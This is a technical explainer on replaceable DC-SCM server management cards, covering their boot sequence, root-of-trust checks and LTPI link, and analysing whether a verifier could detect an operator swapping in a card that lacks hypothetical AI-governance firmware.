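# Replaceable server management cards (DC-SCM) and how to detect an uncontrolled substitute

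## What the management card does and who might want to replace it

A Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) is a small circuit card that carries a server's management and security electronics. It plugs into the main board, the Host Processor Module (HPM), which holds the processors and memory. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body whose members share designs for data-centre hardware, maintains the specification. Manufacturers traditionally soldered these electronics to the main board, but technicians can remove and replace a DC-SCM. Lenovo's *Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) replacement*, part of a server manual, gives procedures for removing and installing the card.

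Easy replacement becomes a problem when someone other than the server's operator relies on the card. Suppose a regulator required the card's firmware to report how the server's AI chips were used. The operator might replace the card with one that runs the server but lacks that firmware, and the regulator would need a way to detect the replacement.

### The parts and their jobs

The card's central part is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that runs independently of the server's main processors and has its own network connection. Virtually every server has one, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023). Administrators use it to switch power, read sensors, update firmware and collect error logs remotely, even when the operating system has crashed. *Improvements to DC-SCM 2.1 reference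 platform* (2026), from the open-source hardware designer Antmicro, describes a BMC on one of the company's cards that read the temperature sensors beside an Intel board's processor and set the fan speed.

A computer can't fully trust a check of its own firmware, because the code that does the checking could itself be false. Designers therefore start the checks from a root of trust, a component that they have to assume works correctly. *Open and Secure System Firmware and Architecture* (Takken, Rosedahl and colleagues, 2022) describes one that IBM designed for a four-processor server then in the laboratory. It starts before the BMC and controls access to the flash memories that hold the firmware. It verifies the first stage of boot code cryptographically and takes the BMC out of reset. Later it blocks writes to forbidden flash addresses, and it can restore the firmware when every stored copy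 is corrupt.

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that stores keys and signs records of which software the server started. To see what it adds, take the distinction that Takken and colleagues draw between secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot is active: the server checks the signature and the hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a firmware image before loading it, and starts a recovery procedure if the check fails. Measured boot is passive. The server hashes each piece of software before running it and sends the result to the TPM, which folds it into a value that it already holds:

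new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order. A server with measured boot alone will start unapproved firmware, but the record will differ from the expected one. That record is more useful to a remote verifier than secure boot, which the verifier cannot observe and which proves nothing unless the verifier knows which signing keys the server accepted.

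The remaining part is a programmable logic chip (a CPLD or an FPGA), whose circuits engineers can change by loading a new configuration instead of making new hardware. One such chip sits on the card and another on the host board. They switch on the server's power supplies in sequence and carry many slow signals between the two boards over a serial link, the LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface (LTPI). Antmicro wrote two configurations for its fan demonstration, one for each side. The company says that, in principle, the same hardware can support a different server with only new configurations.

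One chip can do more than one of these four jobs. On the Project Argus card, which Cloudflare designed with Lenovo, the BMC, the root of trust and the programmable logic are three separate chips. Antmicro's *Modular open source FPGA+SoC DC-SCM 2.1 reference design* (2025) describes an open-source card whose FPGA also serves as the root of trust. That card also has a slot for the flash chip that holds the host's own boot firmware (the UEFI BIOS), and the standard lets the processor on the host board boot from it. Anyone who replaces a card of this design can therefore replace both the first code the main processors run and the component that should check it.

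### Why operators wanted a separate card

One reason to put the BMC on a separate card is the price of circuit boards. Memory and PCIe expansion links are now so fast that main boards need more layers and a more expensive insulating material. The BMC gains nothing from such a board because its own links are much slower. Cloudflare gives 32 billion transfers per second for current PCIe links, against 5 billion for the PCIe link on the common ASPEED AST2600 BMC chip. Cloudflare's new main board needed 14 or more layers, while the BMC and its circuits fitted on 8 or 10 layers of cheaper material.

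A separate card also lets operators upgrade management hardware and processors at different times. They can reuse the card in the next generation of servers, or replace it within a generation and keep the same motherboard. Without a separate card, according to EEJournal, new security requirements such as post-quantum cryptography (methods that should withstand quantum computers) could mean replacing tens of thousands of motherboards.

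Cloudflare used to maintain a separate BMC firmware image for each server platform. It now maintains one image, built from the open-source OpenBMC project, which uses each server's product information to load the right hardware description.

Choice of supplier also matters. BMCs were historically proprietary chips that needed custom software for every new server platform, which Antmicro says tied customers to one vendor. Thomas McCarthy of the firmware company AMI lists a free choice of BMC as one of the card's benefits. His example was a root of trust from AMI and the chip maker Lattice, which the companies planned to show on other firms' DC-SCM 2.0 cards at OCP's 2023 summit. Electronic Design names Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft as adopters of the standard. Intel's list of backers for the wider family of modular server standards also includes AMD, Dell, HPE and Nvidia, and Intel expects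 the companies to save money by sharing development costs.

Card swaps are routine. Technicians replace faulty cards, and a fleet manager may upgrade thousands at once for reasons unrelated to evading rules. A verifier who treated every new card as a violation would get mostly false alarms. The check has to separate acceptable replacements from unacceptable ones, which is much harder than detecting a change.

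### Revisions of the standard, and cards from several makers

The specification's early history is documented mostly in passing references. OpenPOWER Foundation's *ac922interposer*, an adapter design that lets an IBM server accept a DC-SCM, cites a 0.95 draft and targets revision 1.0. Revision 2.0 introduced LTPI, which Antmicro considers the revision's key change. OCP's project page and meeting slides give no release date for 2.0, but it was in use by early 2023, when the slides of Open Compute Project's *DC-MHS 03-15-23* (2023) included revision 2 among the specifications that host board designers must understand.

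Those slides also show revision 2.1 close to completion. It was to add two vertical card shapes and some alternative uses for existing pins, and to correct errors. The 2.1 specification became available in June 2023, according to the timeline in Open Compute Project's *08/16/23 DC-MHS Public Meeting* (2023). Open Compute Project's *Server* page lists revision 2.2 as current, without a date, and also lists a sub-project for DC-SCM 3.0.

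Cards that comply with the standard have not always fit every board. Revision 2.0 left several design choices to implementers, as Cloudflare points out, and the Argus documents exist partly to settle them. In March 2023 OCP's working group was also preparing "HPM Common Circuits Type 1", a design specification meant to make host boards behave consistently whichever processor they carry. Each such step makes cards easier to interchange. Separate groups govern the card and the host boards, according to the Open Compute Project's *Modular Hardware System* page, so a new security requirement for both sides of the connector would probably need work in both groups.

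Several companies make cards or publish designs for them. Flex (2025) markets two models. Axiado, a hardware-security company, has announced a family of cards (Briodagh, 2023, *Axiado Announces New Data Center Security Modules*). Its engineers also wrote an open card specification, *Project Tahoe DC-SCM 2.0* (Kondapalli, Gopal and colleagues, 2023). *Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gives the full design of the Argus card, which is meant to work with many different host boards. Two small screws hold the card in place.

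| Card | DC-SCM revision | Main chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flex SCM202A | 2.0 | ASPEED AST2600 (BMC), ASPEED AST1060 (root of trust), Infineon SLB 9672 (TPM) | Commercial |
| Flex SCM202B | 2.1, with Type 1 pin-out | Same as SCM202A | Commercial |
| Axiado SCM3000 family | 2.0 | Axiado Trusted Control/Compute Unit | Commercial, announced 2023 |
| Project Argus (Cloudflare and Lenovo) | 2.0 | ASPEED AST2600 (BMC), ASPEED AST1060 (root of trust), Lattice MachXO3D (logic) | Published design for Cloudflare's own servers |
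| Antmicro reference card | 2.1 | NXP i.MX943 (BMC), Lattice CertusPro-NX (logic and root of trust) | Open-source reference design |

The Flex and Argus cards share their two most important chips, so an inspector could not tell from their part numbers alone which of the two designs was installed or what firmware it ran. Flex also offers to add or remove components on request, and Antmicro reports that customers frequently want its card adapted to their own servers. A verifier should therefore assume that an operator with a budget can buy a custom card as a normal engineering service.

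IBM has shown that a replacement card can differ greatly from the original. Takken and colleagues describe an IBM AC922 server in which a DC-SCM from Antmicro replaced the existing BMC card. The new BMC was a processor implemented in an FPGA, with open-source firmware, and the server booted and was fully operational. The experiment needed a custom adapter and people who knew the machine well, and nothing in the server checked for the change. Still, it shows that engineering effort can be the only obstacle to replacing a server's original management controller.

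### Governance firmware and the uncontrolled card

Governance firmware would be code that reports or restricts the use of AI hardware under a rule that someone other than the operator has set. It might periodically sign a statement of how many AI accelerators the server contains, or keep them powered off without a current licence. The management card is a natural candidate to run it because the BMC already controls power, takes inventory of devices and has a network connection that does not depend on the main processors. These features do not settle whether the card is a suitable place for governance firmware, and other hardware could also run it.

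The public descriptions of the cards from Cloudflare, Flex and Antmicro do not mention governance firmware. They cover server management, firmware security and recovery, all on behalf of the machine's owner. Other cards or a customer's private build could still include governance firmware, but these descriptions give no sign that it is a standard feature. The case is hypothetical for now, although the hardware exists.

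An uncontrolled card is any card, from any manufacturer, that manages the server without running the required governance firmware. A genuine new card is uncontrolled if it carries only the maker's normal firmware, even though it would pass a test for counterfeits. The original card also becomes uncontrolled if the operator replaces its firmware. A spare from a different manufacturer is acceptable if it runs the required code and can prove it.

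### Defending the owner, and checking the operator

Server security normally assumes an owner who wants to keep outsiders out. *Common Security Threats v1.0* (Edery, King and colleagues, 2020), written for OCP, describes this view and treats firmware as the main thing to protect. The attackers it covers may run software on the server or get brief physical access to it. The defences include secure boot and attestation, in which a device provides signed evidence about its identity and the firmware it runs.

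Some of the threats they describe are close to a card swap. In one, an attacker replaces the root of trust with a look-alike, which they counter with requirements for tamper resistance. In another, an attacker connects a rogue device that mimics legitimate hardware. Their remedy is to give each root of trust a unique identity that nobody can clone, so that the owner can keep a list of known devices and reject the rest.

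The paper excludes several other threats. An attacker might swap some other component on the circuit board for a malicious copy, but the paper assumes that physical security keeps such people away from the machine. It also assumes that the factory is secure when the root of trust receives its identity, and it leaves insider attacks inside a secure facility for future work. A DC-SCM fits awkwardly into this division between covered and excluded threats, because the root of trust, which the paper aims to protect against replacement, now sits on a part that technicians routinely replace.

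These assumptions are reasonable for the owner of a data centre, who controls who enters and hires the staff. The people who write the rules share that position. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, Edery and colleagues) has contributors from Microsoft, Google and Facebook, which buy servers in very large numbers, and from component makers such as Intel, Broadcom and Microchip.

In governance, the operator becomes the party that the verifier checks. The operator has the keys to the building, administrator rights on every machine, a stock of spare parts and plenty of time, so the assumption of limited physical access fails. Other protections still work technically, but the wrong party controls them. In the scheme of Edery and colleagues, for example, the owner signs the table of keys that determines which devices count as genuine. An operator who also owns the server could approve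 an uncontrolled card by adding an entry to the table, and every check would then pass as designed.

An owner who finds an unknown card in a server will investigate, because it may belong to an intruder, but an operator who installed the card on purpose has no reason to report it. Most operators would presumably comply, and an honest one would want to know if a rogue employee or a supplier had swapped a card, so the two models overlap in practice. Still, a design that has to work against a dishonest operator cannot depend on the operator's reports.

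Many of the existing mechanisms are still useful. A signature that proves a chip's identity to the owner can also prove it to an outsider. But the verifier, or someone the verifier trusts, also has to hold the list of acceptable cards and firmware and receive fresh evidence after every restart. The operator must not have access to the key that signs this evidence.

The host board could detect a new card at power-on. Another chip in the server or the operator's own inventory software could also detect it, and an outside verifier could do so through signed messages or by sending an inspector. These checks are not equally reliable, because the operator can rewrite the inventory and may be able to reconfigure the board. A designer therefore has to decide who must be able to detect a replacement, and what evidence can reach that party without the operator's honest cooperation.

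## How a server with a replaceable card starts, step by step

A server starts up through a series of checks in which one component tests another before letting it run. The order and direction of those checks determine whether anything inside the server would react to a new card. The Project Argus specification, by Nguyen and colleagues, lists the whole sequence in 14 steps. The card checks its own firmware and then identifies the host board, but the board does not authenticate the card in any of the listed steps.

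The sequence passes through six power states:

- **G3:** The server has no input power.
- **Pre-STBY:** The card has power, but the host board's standby circuits do not.
- **STBY:** The card has told the board to switch on its standby circuits.
- **Pre-S5:** The board's standby voltages settle and the card releases the board from reset.
- **S5:** The host is off but ready to start.
- **S0:** The host is running.

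### Power and the presence pins

In G3, a coin-cell battery powers only a few circuits, such as an optional one that records when the chassis is opened. When someone connects the server to power, its power supplies deliver 12 volts to the host board. The board passes the 12 volts to the card through an eFuse, an electronic switch that cuts off excessive current.

Two presence pins on the connector show whether a card is fully seated. The board connects one to ground, and the other runs from the card to the board's eFuse and logic chips. This wiring suggests that the ground connection passes through the card and back to the board, where the resulting low voltage turns on the eFuse. *OCP DC-SCM r2p1 v1p1 RC2-based HCC Type 1 Ver1p0*, an April 2024 pin table that a user uploaded to Scribd, also shows that the ground pins touch first, followed by the presence and 12-volt pins.

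This is the only test the board performs on the card in the Argus list. It shows that a card is in the slot but not which card it is, so a verifier who needs to identify the card has to do so another way.

The presence test is partly optional. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that the board cut standby power when it detects no card, and they strongly encourage an eFuse that depends on the presence pins. They let designers leave it out because a screw and an internal lock already hold the Argus card in place. Elsewhere they require an eFuse on the board to protect the card from excessive current, so presumably only its link to the presence pins is optional.

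The specification does not support inserting or removing the card while it has power. A normal swap therefore requires shutting down the server, and a remote verifier would temporarily lose contact with it. Maintenance and power failures also interrupt contact, so an interruption alone is weak evidence that someone changed the card.

### The card checks its own firmware

Once the card has 12 volts, its regulators power the root of trust and the BMC. They also send a little power back through the connector to a memory chip on the host board. That chip holds the board's FRU record, a short block of data that identifies a replaceable part. The card can therefore read the record while the rest of the board is off.

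The root of trust starts first and checks its own firmware. The manufacturer encrypts the chip's firmware image, computes a SHA-384 hash of the encrypted image and signs the hash with a private key. It also writes the matching public key into the chip's one-time-programmable memory. At start-up the chip loads the image into its internal memory, reads the public key and runs the image only if

Verify(public key, SHA-384(encrypted image), signature) = true

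Nguyen and colleagues call this root of trust immutable because it is implemented in hardware, but their feature list includes updating its firmware in the field. Presumably only the chip's built-in boot code and the keys cannot change. A verifier who has recorded the chip's identity would still need evidence of the firmware version it is running.

The root of trust then checks the signature on the BMC's firmware. If the primary copy fails, the root of trust checks a fallback copy. If both fail, the BMC does not start. If either copy passes, the root of trust releases the BMC from reset, the signal that holds a chip inactive.

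The root of trust then follows the same procedure for the UEFI firmware. If the primary and fallback copies both fail the check, the UEFI firmware does not start. This firmware is for the host, but the Argus card stores it in its own flash memory, so the card is again checking its own contents. The root of trust repeats the UEFI check when the host resets and the BMC check when the BMC resets.

None of these checks involves the host board. A replacement card comes with its own root of trust, keys and firmware, so all its signatures can be valid even if it lacks governance firmware.

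The root of trust does not authenticate the configuration of the card's programmable logic chip, a Lattice CPLD, even though this chip drives the enable and reset signals to the host board. The Argus design relies instead on the CPLD's own secure boot and on a second copy of the configuration inside the chip. A verifier who wants to account for all the firmware on the card therefore needs separate evidence about the CPLD.

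### The card identifies the host board

As Argus requires, the BMC now starts far enough to read the board's FRU record over I2C, a simple two-wire connection. Most of the connector is still inactive. In the pin table on Scribd, the supply for the FRU memory, one I2C bus and the enable signal work from Pre-STBY, but the LTPI link works only from S5.

The DC-SCM part of the record contains these items:

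- a number that identifies OCP as the owner of the record format
- the revisions of DC-SCM and LTPI
- a card-type field with no defined types yet
- 32 bytes for the maker's own data, such as a board ID and type.

The record also has two checksums, values that make the bytes they cover add up to zero (modulo 256). Checksums reveal accidental damage, but anyone who changes the record can recalculate them, and the specified fields include no signature. The FRU record is enough for the card to choose the right settings, but a design that needs proof of the board's identity must therefore add cryptography.

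According to Nguyen and colleagues, the card uses the record to select actions such as updating the BMC's firmware or the host board's FPGA. Antmicro's DC-SCM 2.1 design uses the record more directly. The card's FPGA reads a description of the board and reconfigures itself to match the board's signals before the host starts. A card that adapts to many boards is useful to an operator, but this also means that the record does little to tie a board to one card.

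In the same step, the Argus BMC may authenticate the host board cryptographically. Nguyen and colleagues mark this as optional and do not specify a protocol, the keys or what happens if authentication fails. They also reserve a bus between the card and the processor for processor attestation on Intel platforms, presumably so that the card can check the processor as well as the board.

At least one manufacturer sells servers with a cryptographic link of this kind. HPE's *Security management of DC-SCM* describes a procedure that binds a card to a host board so that the system can detect an unauthorised replacement of the board. In the governance problem, the board stays and the card changes, so a verifier can't assume that this procedure would also detect a substitute card.

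### When the card does not recognise the board

If the BMC does not recognise the FRU record, it loads a minimal device tree and the start-up sequence halts. A device tree is a data file that describes a computer's hardware to its operating system. The BMC also loads the minimal device tree if it cannot find the one for the card's vendor.

In this mode the BMC runs the fans at 80% and provides a remote console, remote keyboard and screen access, and firmware updates. An administrator could install support for the unfamiliar board through a firmware update.

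The specification is unclear about whether the host can still start. The minimal mode should include commands to power the host on and off and to reset it, but the sequence has halted before the board's standby circuits receive power. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain how to reconcile these requirements, and they leave error handling in the power sequence outside the specification. Manufacturers might differ on whether an administrator can override the halt. Anyone who wants to rely on the halt as a safeguard should test it with the installed firmware.

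The halt protects against a mismatch between a board and the card's software. But a new card with a device tree for the board will recognise the record and continue starting, regardless of who made the card or what else its firmware does.

### The enable, ready and reset signals

After the compatibility check passes, the card asserts the enable signal, HPM_STBY_EN, and the board switches on its standby circuits. The board then checks its standby voltages. When all are within limits, it returns the ready signal, HPM_STBY_RDY, and the card's CPLD releases the board from reset.

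The reset signal is harder to follow than the other two. In step 6, the root of trust checks the UEFI firmware and then releases PFR_HPM_STBY_RST_N. In step 10, the CPLD releases HPM_STBY_RST_N. But step 13 describes security services that finish before the PFR signal is released, even though that release already happened in step 6. The root of trust probably removes its own hold early, and the CPLD keeps the board in reset until later. A designer whose check depends on this order should measure the signals on a real card.

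The power-up order limits when the host board can check the card. The card checks whether the board is compatible before the board's standby circuits have power. To authenticate the card before acting on the enable signal, the board therefore needs a checking chip powered during Pre-STBY. Alternatively, the board could switch on its standby circuits as usual and authenticate the card before letting the processors start. This needs fewer changes to the power design, but the card will already control several of the board's signals by then.

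One of those connections is the Argus card's JTAG interface, which is used to program and debug chips. The BMC can use it to program the logic chips on the host board. The pin table on Scribd lists the JTAG pins as available from STBY. If the board's CPLD is supposed to authenticate the card, the card must not be able to replace the CPLD's configuration without permission from someone the verifier trusts.

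### The BMC's grant of host power

The board's CPLD next enables the processor and chipset, and the server enters S5 with the host still off. A request to start the host can come from several sources, including the power buttons on the card and the board. The host typically stays off until the BMC grants the request, which gives the card time to finish its security services and attestation. The board's CPLD then switches on the remaining supplies in order, and the host reaches S0.

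The processors then read the UEFI firmware from the card's flash memory. Some processors can check this firmware independently of the card before running it.

The grant is the last point in the sequence at which the card can keep the host off. Governance firmware could enforce a licence here by withholding the grant, but only while its own card is installed. Nguyen and colleagues attach no signature or key to the grant, and their listed sequence gives the board's CPLD no way to distinguish the original card from another. The CPLD would therefore act on a grant from a different card in the slot.

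### Virtual reseat

A virtual reseat restarts the host board as if someone had removed the card and put it back. The card withdraws the enable signal, and the server returns to Pre-STBY. The board's power rails switch off or drain to below 5% of their normal voltage and stay that way until the card asserts the signal again. The board then returns to STBY, and its power comes back automatically.

An administrator can use a virtual reseat to clear a fault remotely. The card keeps its power throughout, and nothing in the process requires it to restart. Nguyen and colleagues do not state that the root of trust or the BMC repeats its start-up checks.

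The board may lose and regain power many times with the same card installed, so a record of board power losses would be a poor indicator of swaps. A virtual reseat also doesn't replace a fresh check of the card. If a rule requires new attestation after every restart, it should specify whether a virtual reseat counts as a restart, and the verifier's request should make the card produce new evidence each time.

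### How Project Tahoe differs

The October 2023 specification for Axiado's card, Project Tahoe, has almost the same 14 steps, but the hardware is different. Kondapalli and colleagues put the root of trust, the BMC and the TPM in one chip, the AX3000, which performs the checks that Argus divides between two chips.

A small processor inside the AX3000 chip starts from read-only memory, copies code from external flash memory and authenticates it. The chip gets the seed for its secret keys from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences between chips. The chip then authenticates and measures the BMC and UEFI firmware before releasing the host from reset. An outside verifier could use these measurements if the chip signs and sends them.

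The Tahoe card's programmable logic has less protection because its AMD FPGA supports neither secure boot nor a second boot image in the current version. On the other hand, the connector table appears to assign the enable, ready and reset signals to pins on the AX3000, whereas the Argus card routes them through its CPLD. If so, the AX3000, which checks compatibility, can signal the result directly to the board. However, the Tahoe step list still has the FPGA release the reset signal, so the final wiring is somewhat uncertain.

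Tahoe is also less complete. It marks the section on system firmware as not applicable and does not define the fallback images or the minimal BMC mode that Argus describes. One sentence in the passage on virtual reseats reverses the meaning of the enable signal, apparently by mistake.

The Tahoe and Argus specifications are not independent evidence of what the standard requires. Tahoe's step list refers readers to sections 16.2.2 to 16.2.4 for the firmware checks. Those sections exist in Argus but not in Tahoe, so the Tahoe list was probably adapted from Argus. The two documents also share a small error in the FRU layout, where the maker's data begin one byte before the reserved bytes end.

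### What the base specification may require

It remains unclear whether the base specification requires the host board to authenticate the card, permits it to, or omits this step. The card designs do not settle the question.

In Argus, Nguyen and colleagues state that their power states adhere to revision 2.0, so it would be surprising if they had left out a mandatory step in the shared start-up sequence. But their document does not cover the host board, so the base specification could contain a requirement for board makers that never appears in the design of a card.

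There is even less evidence for later revisions. The working group did not list authentication among its planned changes for 2.1. The pin table on Scribd, which follows the 2.1 connector, has no pin reserved for authenticating the card, but this is weak evidence because a board could authenticate a card over an existing bus. The Argus and Tahoe specifications both implement 2.0, so they provide no evidence about 2.2.

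A verifier should therefore check which revision of the standard a board follows, and then what its maker built. If the standard only permits the board to authenticate the card, two compliant boards could behave differently. It is safest to assume that a board accepts any compatible card until its maker documents an authentication check and a test shows that the board rejects an unapproved card.

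### The Argus checks in order

| Step | Actor | Thing checked | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Power to the card | Host board's eFuse, if linked to the presence pins | Whether a card is fully seated | Card receives no power |
| 3. Power on the card | Card's voltage regulators | No identity check | Error handling not specified |
| 4. Root of trust starts | Root of trust on the card | Signature on its own firmware | Image does not run; the chip has a recovery function |
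| 5. BMC starts | Root of trust on the card | Signature on the BMC firmware | Tries the fallback copy; if that fails, BMC does not start |
| 6. UEFI check | Root of trust on the card | Signature on the UEFI firmware | Tries the fallback copy; if that fails, UEFI does not start |
| 7. Board identification | BMC on the card | Host board's FRU record | BMC enters minimal mode and the sequence halts |
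| 7. Board authentication (optional) | BMC on the card | Host board's cryptographic identity | Not specified |
| 8. Enable signal | Card | Whether the compatibility check passed | Board's standby circuits stay off |
| 9. Ready signal | Host board | Its own standby voltages | No ready signal; further handling not specified |
| 10–12. Reset release and S5 | Card's CPLD, then host board's CPLD | No identity check | Error handling not specified |
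| 13–14. Host power | BMC on the card, then host board's CPLD | Whether the BMC has granted power | Host typically stays off |

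## What the LTPI link carries and what it proves

After the server reaches S5, the programmable logic chips on the card and the host board set up the LTPI link. The link won't start if its two ends are incompatible, so a working link is evidence that they are compatible, but not that the right card is in the slot. LTPI's messages contain no cryptographic identity or signature, although the link is fast enough to carry an authentication exchange between other components.

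### Why LTPI replaced two older links

Many of the signals between a card and a board are general-purpose input/output (GPIO) signals, which are simple on/off signals whose meaning the designer chooses. Version 1.0 of the DC-SCM standard used Serial GPIO (SGPIO), which sends many of these signals one after another over a few wires. Intel's *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface (LTPI) IP User Guide* (2025) describes LTPI as a higher-bandwidth, more scalable replacement for two SGPIO interfaces.

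LTPI also carries other traffic, including I2C and UART (the serial port typically used for text consoles). It runs over low-voltage differential signalling (LVDS), which represents each bit as a small voltage difference between two wires. Most CPLDs and FPGAs support LVDS, according to Lattice Semiconductor's *DC-SCM LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface*, so most card and board makers can use chips they already know. The same source describes a version in which one card manages two host boards, so a verifier can't assume that a data centre has as many cards as boards.

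### What the link carries

The logic chip at each end packs the signals into fixed-length messages called frames, and the chip at the other end unpacks them. Engineers call this tunnelling because the devices on either side can behave as if ordinary wires connected them.

GPIO signals come in two classes, low-latency and normal-latency. Each low-latency signal has its own bit in every frame, so it updates with every frame. Normal-latency signals share 16 slots in the standard frame, and a counter in the frame identifies which 16 signals it contains. Intel allows up to 1,024 normal-latency signals, which would need 64 frames for a full update.

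A UART signal changes too quickly for one sample per frame to capture, so the sending chip samples it three times per frame and the receiving chip reproduces the samples in order. The standard frame has space for two UARTs.

I2C is harder to tunnel because the two devices on an I2C bus take turns and acknowledge each other. Lattice Semiconductor's *DC-SCM LTPI IP Core* (2022), a guide for engineers who add LTPI to a logic chip, describes the solution. The chip next to the sending device detects each event on the bus, such as the start of a message or a single data bit, and transmits a 4-bit code for it. The chip at the far end recreates the event on its own bus and sends back a confirmation. Meanwhile, the first chip holds the bus clock low to make the sending device wait. A standard frame carries six I2C buses this way.

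The frame also reserves 32 bits for signals that the server's maker defines. A separate data channel lets the BMC read and write memory addresses on the host board, up to four bytes at a time. Unlike the other channels, it uses the link only when there is a request to send.

### How the two ends set up the link

Every frame has 16 bytes. The first is a special symbol that marks the start of the frame, and the second gives the frame's subtype. Thirteen bytes of content follow, and the last byte is a checksum. The content depends on the stage of the set-up:

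| Frame | Sender | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Link-detect | Both | LTPI version and supported speeds |
| Link-speed | Both | LTPI version and chosen speed |
| Advertise | Both | 16-bit platform ID, supported channels and features |
| Configure | Card | Features the card requests |
| Accept | Host board | Features the board accepts |
| I/O | Both | GPIO, UART, I2C and maker-defined signals |
| Data | Both | Low-latency GPIO, and a tag, command, address and data for the data channel |

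Link set-up starts at 25 MHz, a speed that every implementation must support. Both ends send link-detect frames continuously. According to Lattice Semiconductor, each end finds the frame boundaries and waits for three frames with correct checksums. It then continues until it has received seven more frames in a row and sent at least 255. If the other end moves on to the next stage first, it does the same immediately.

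The two ends now choose the fastest speed they both support. For example, if a card supports 25, 100 and 200 MHz and a board supports 25 and 100 MHz, they choose 100 MHz. They confirm the choice with link-speed frames and go back to link detection if they have not agreed after 255 frames.

Both ends then switch to the new speed and send advertise frames for at least a millisecond, which also gives the link time to stabilise. These frames list the channels each end supports, the number of normal-latency signals and the speeds of the I2C buses and UARTs.

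The card chooses the features it wants from this list and requests them in configure frames. The board answers with accept frames, which contain only the features that appear in both the request and its own list:

accepted features = requested features AND board's features

UART speed is an exception, because the board accepts any speed up to its maximum. If the accepted features do not match the request within 32 frames, the card returns to the advertise stage and can request something else. If they match, the card starts sending I/O frames. The board does the same when it receives them, and the link is then in normal operation.

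This negotiation gives the board a way to decline a feature but no message for rejecting a card because of its identity.

### How the link catches errors

The checksum at the end of each frame is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats the subtype and content bytes as one long binary polynomial and calculates

CRC = remainder of (frame polynomial × x⁸) ÷ (x⁸ + x² + x + 1)

The receiver recalculates the CRC and discards the frame if the result differs. The CRC has 256 possible values, so about one in 256 thoroughly scrambled frames would pass by chance. This hardly matters for a GPIO signal, because the next frame contains a new value.

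If a data frame carrying a memory request has an error, the end that detects it drops the frame and returns an error code. The card then ends the transaction and reports the failure to the BMC. If several frames in a row are lost, the link restarts its set-up from the beginning. Lattice Semiconductor's guide gives the limit in normal operation as three frames in its text but apparently seven in its diagram, so a designer who depends on the exact number should test it.

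Like the checksums in the FRU record, the CRC uses no secret key, so a correct value doesn't show who sent the frame.

### Why a working link does not identify the card

A working link shows that the other end implements a compatible version of LTPI. Such an implementation is easy to obtain, since several chip makers offer ready-made ones, including Microchip's *CoreLTPI* and Altera's *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface IP*. The Open Compute Project's *DC-SCM LTPI Reference Implementation* (2023) also provides source code for both ends under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

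The two ends of the link also exchange and compare lists of their features, but at this stage they do not test whether the features work. If a card lists an I2C bus that it lacks, the error might not show up until something tries to use the bus. None of the standard features covers governance firmware, so a card with the required firmware and one without it could send identical lists.

A working link does not prove that a particular trusted card is at the other end. The only field that resembles an identity is the 16-bit platform ID in the advertise frame. Intel says the maker of the card or board defines this ID. In Lattice's version, an engineer sets it when generating the logic design, so all cards with the same design would normally send the same number. The ID is unsigned, the configure and accept frames do not repeat it, and Lattice's test for a match compares only features.

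The frames are also too small for a digital signature. A common type that uses 384-bit elliptic curves takes up 96 bytes, and a frame has only 13 bytes of content. A maker could define its own use for the eight bytes of feature data in the advertise frame, but a fixed value there would not prove identity, because any device that knew the value could send it. The verifier needs an answer that depends on both a secret key inside the card and a new random challenge.

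The Lattice and Intel guides describe products that implement the standard, so the text of the standard remains the final authority. But both guides give the same basic frame layout, and a mandatory signature field would have to appear in both.

A failed link is also weak evidence of an unauthorised card, because two genuine products can implement details of the protocol differently. Before a 2023 interoperability demonstration, the Open Compute Project clarified how to calculate the CRC and lengthened one set-up timeout. A verifier should treat a link failure as a fault to investigate.

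### What changed with DC-SCM 2.1 and 2.2

DC-SCM 2.0 uses LTPI 1.0. Lattice Semiconductor's *DC-SCM LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface (LTPI) IP Core* pairs DC-SCM 2.1 with LTPI 1.1, and the company's *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface Reference Design* pairs DC-SCM 2.2 with LTPI 1.2.

The change list for the OCP reference code shows some of the differences. The update for LTPI 1.1, from May 2025, made I2C tunnelling more reliable. Each end must now send certain confirmations at least three times, and the other end must receive at least one of them correctly. The update for LTPI 1.2, from December 2025, expanded the rules for handling errors, changed the timeout for choosing a speed and revised the conditions for treating the link as lost. The card must also receive at least one link-speed frame from the board before it moves on, whereas in Lattice's 2022 guide it only had to send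 seven.

The list includes no authentication, signatures or new identity field. It records changes to one implementation, so it might omit some optional parts of the standard, but the developers describe that implementation as compliant with LTPI 1.2. A verifier should therefore expect a link under DC-SCM 2.2 to recover better from errors but to reveal no more about the card's identity.

In the 1.2 update, the developers renamed the "LTPI version" field "LTPI revision". Lattice lists its product for DC-SCM 2.2 as "Rev 1.2, Ver 1.0", and Intel's design always reports version 1.0. A check that compares these numbers could give the wrong result unless it accounts for the convention each maker follows.

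### Whether the link could carry an authentication exchange

LTPI could still carry messages that other components use to prove their identity. The largest item in such an exchange is usually a certificate chain, a series of signed statements that connects a device's key to an authority the verifier trusts. Suppose the chain is 4,096 bytes long and the card sends it through the data channel.

LTPI encodes each 8-bit byte as 10 bits to keep the electrical signal reliable, so a 16-byte frame takes 160 bits on the wire. At 25 MHz with one bit per clock cycle, the link carries 25 million bits per second:

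160 ÷ 25,000,000 = 6.4 microseconds per frame

The top speed depends on the product. Intel lists clock speeds up to 250 MHz, and Lattice's 2022 design reaches 400 MHz. Both can send two bits per clock cycle, which gives 500 and 800 million bits per second. At the higher rate, a frame takes 0.2 microseconds to send.

Each transaction on the data channel moves at most four bytes, so the chain needs 1,024 transactions. Lattice Semiconductor estimates that a transaction takes about 10 to 15 frames when the device on the board responds immediately. Lattice's design handles one transaction at a time, so the whole chain needs 10,240 to 15,360 frames. If other makers' designs need about as many frames, the times are:

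| Data rate | Example | One frame | 4,096-byte chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Mbit/s | Slowest speed, which every product supports | 6.4 µs | 66–98 ms |
| 200 Mbit/s | Microchip's maximum | 0.8 µs | 8–12 ms |
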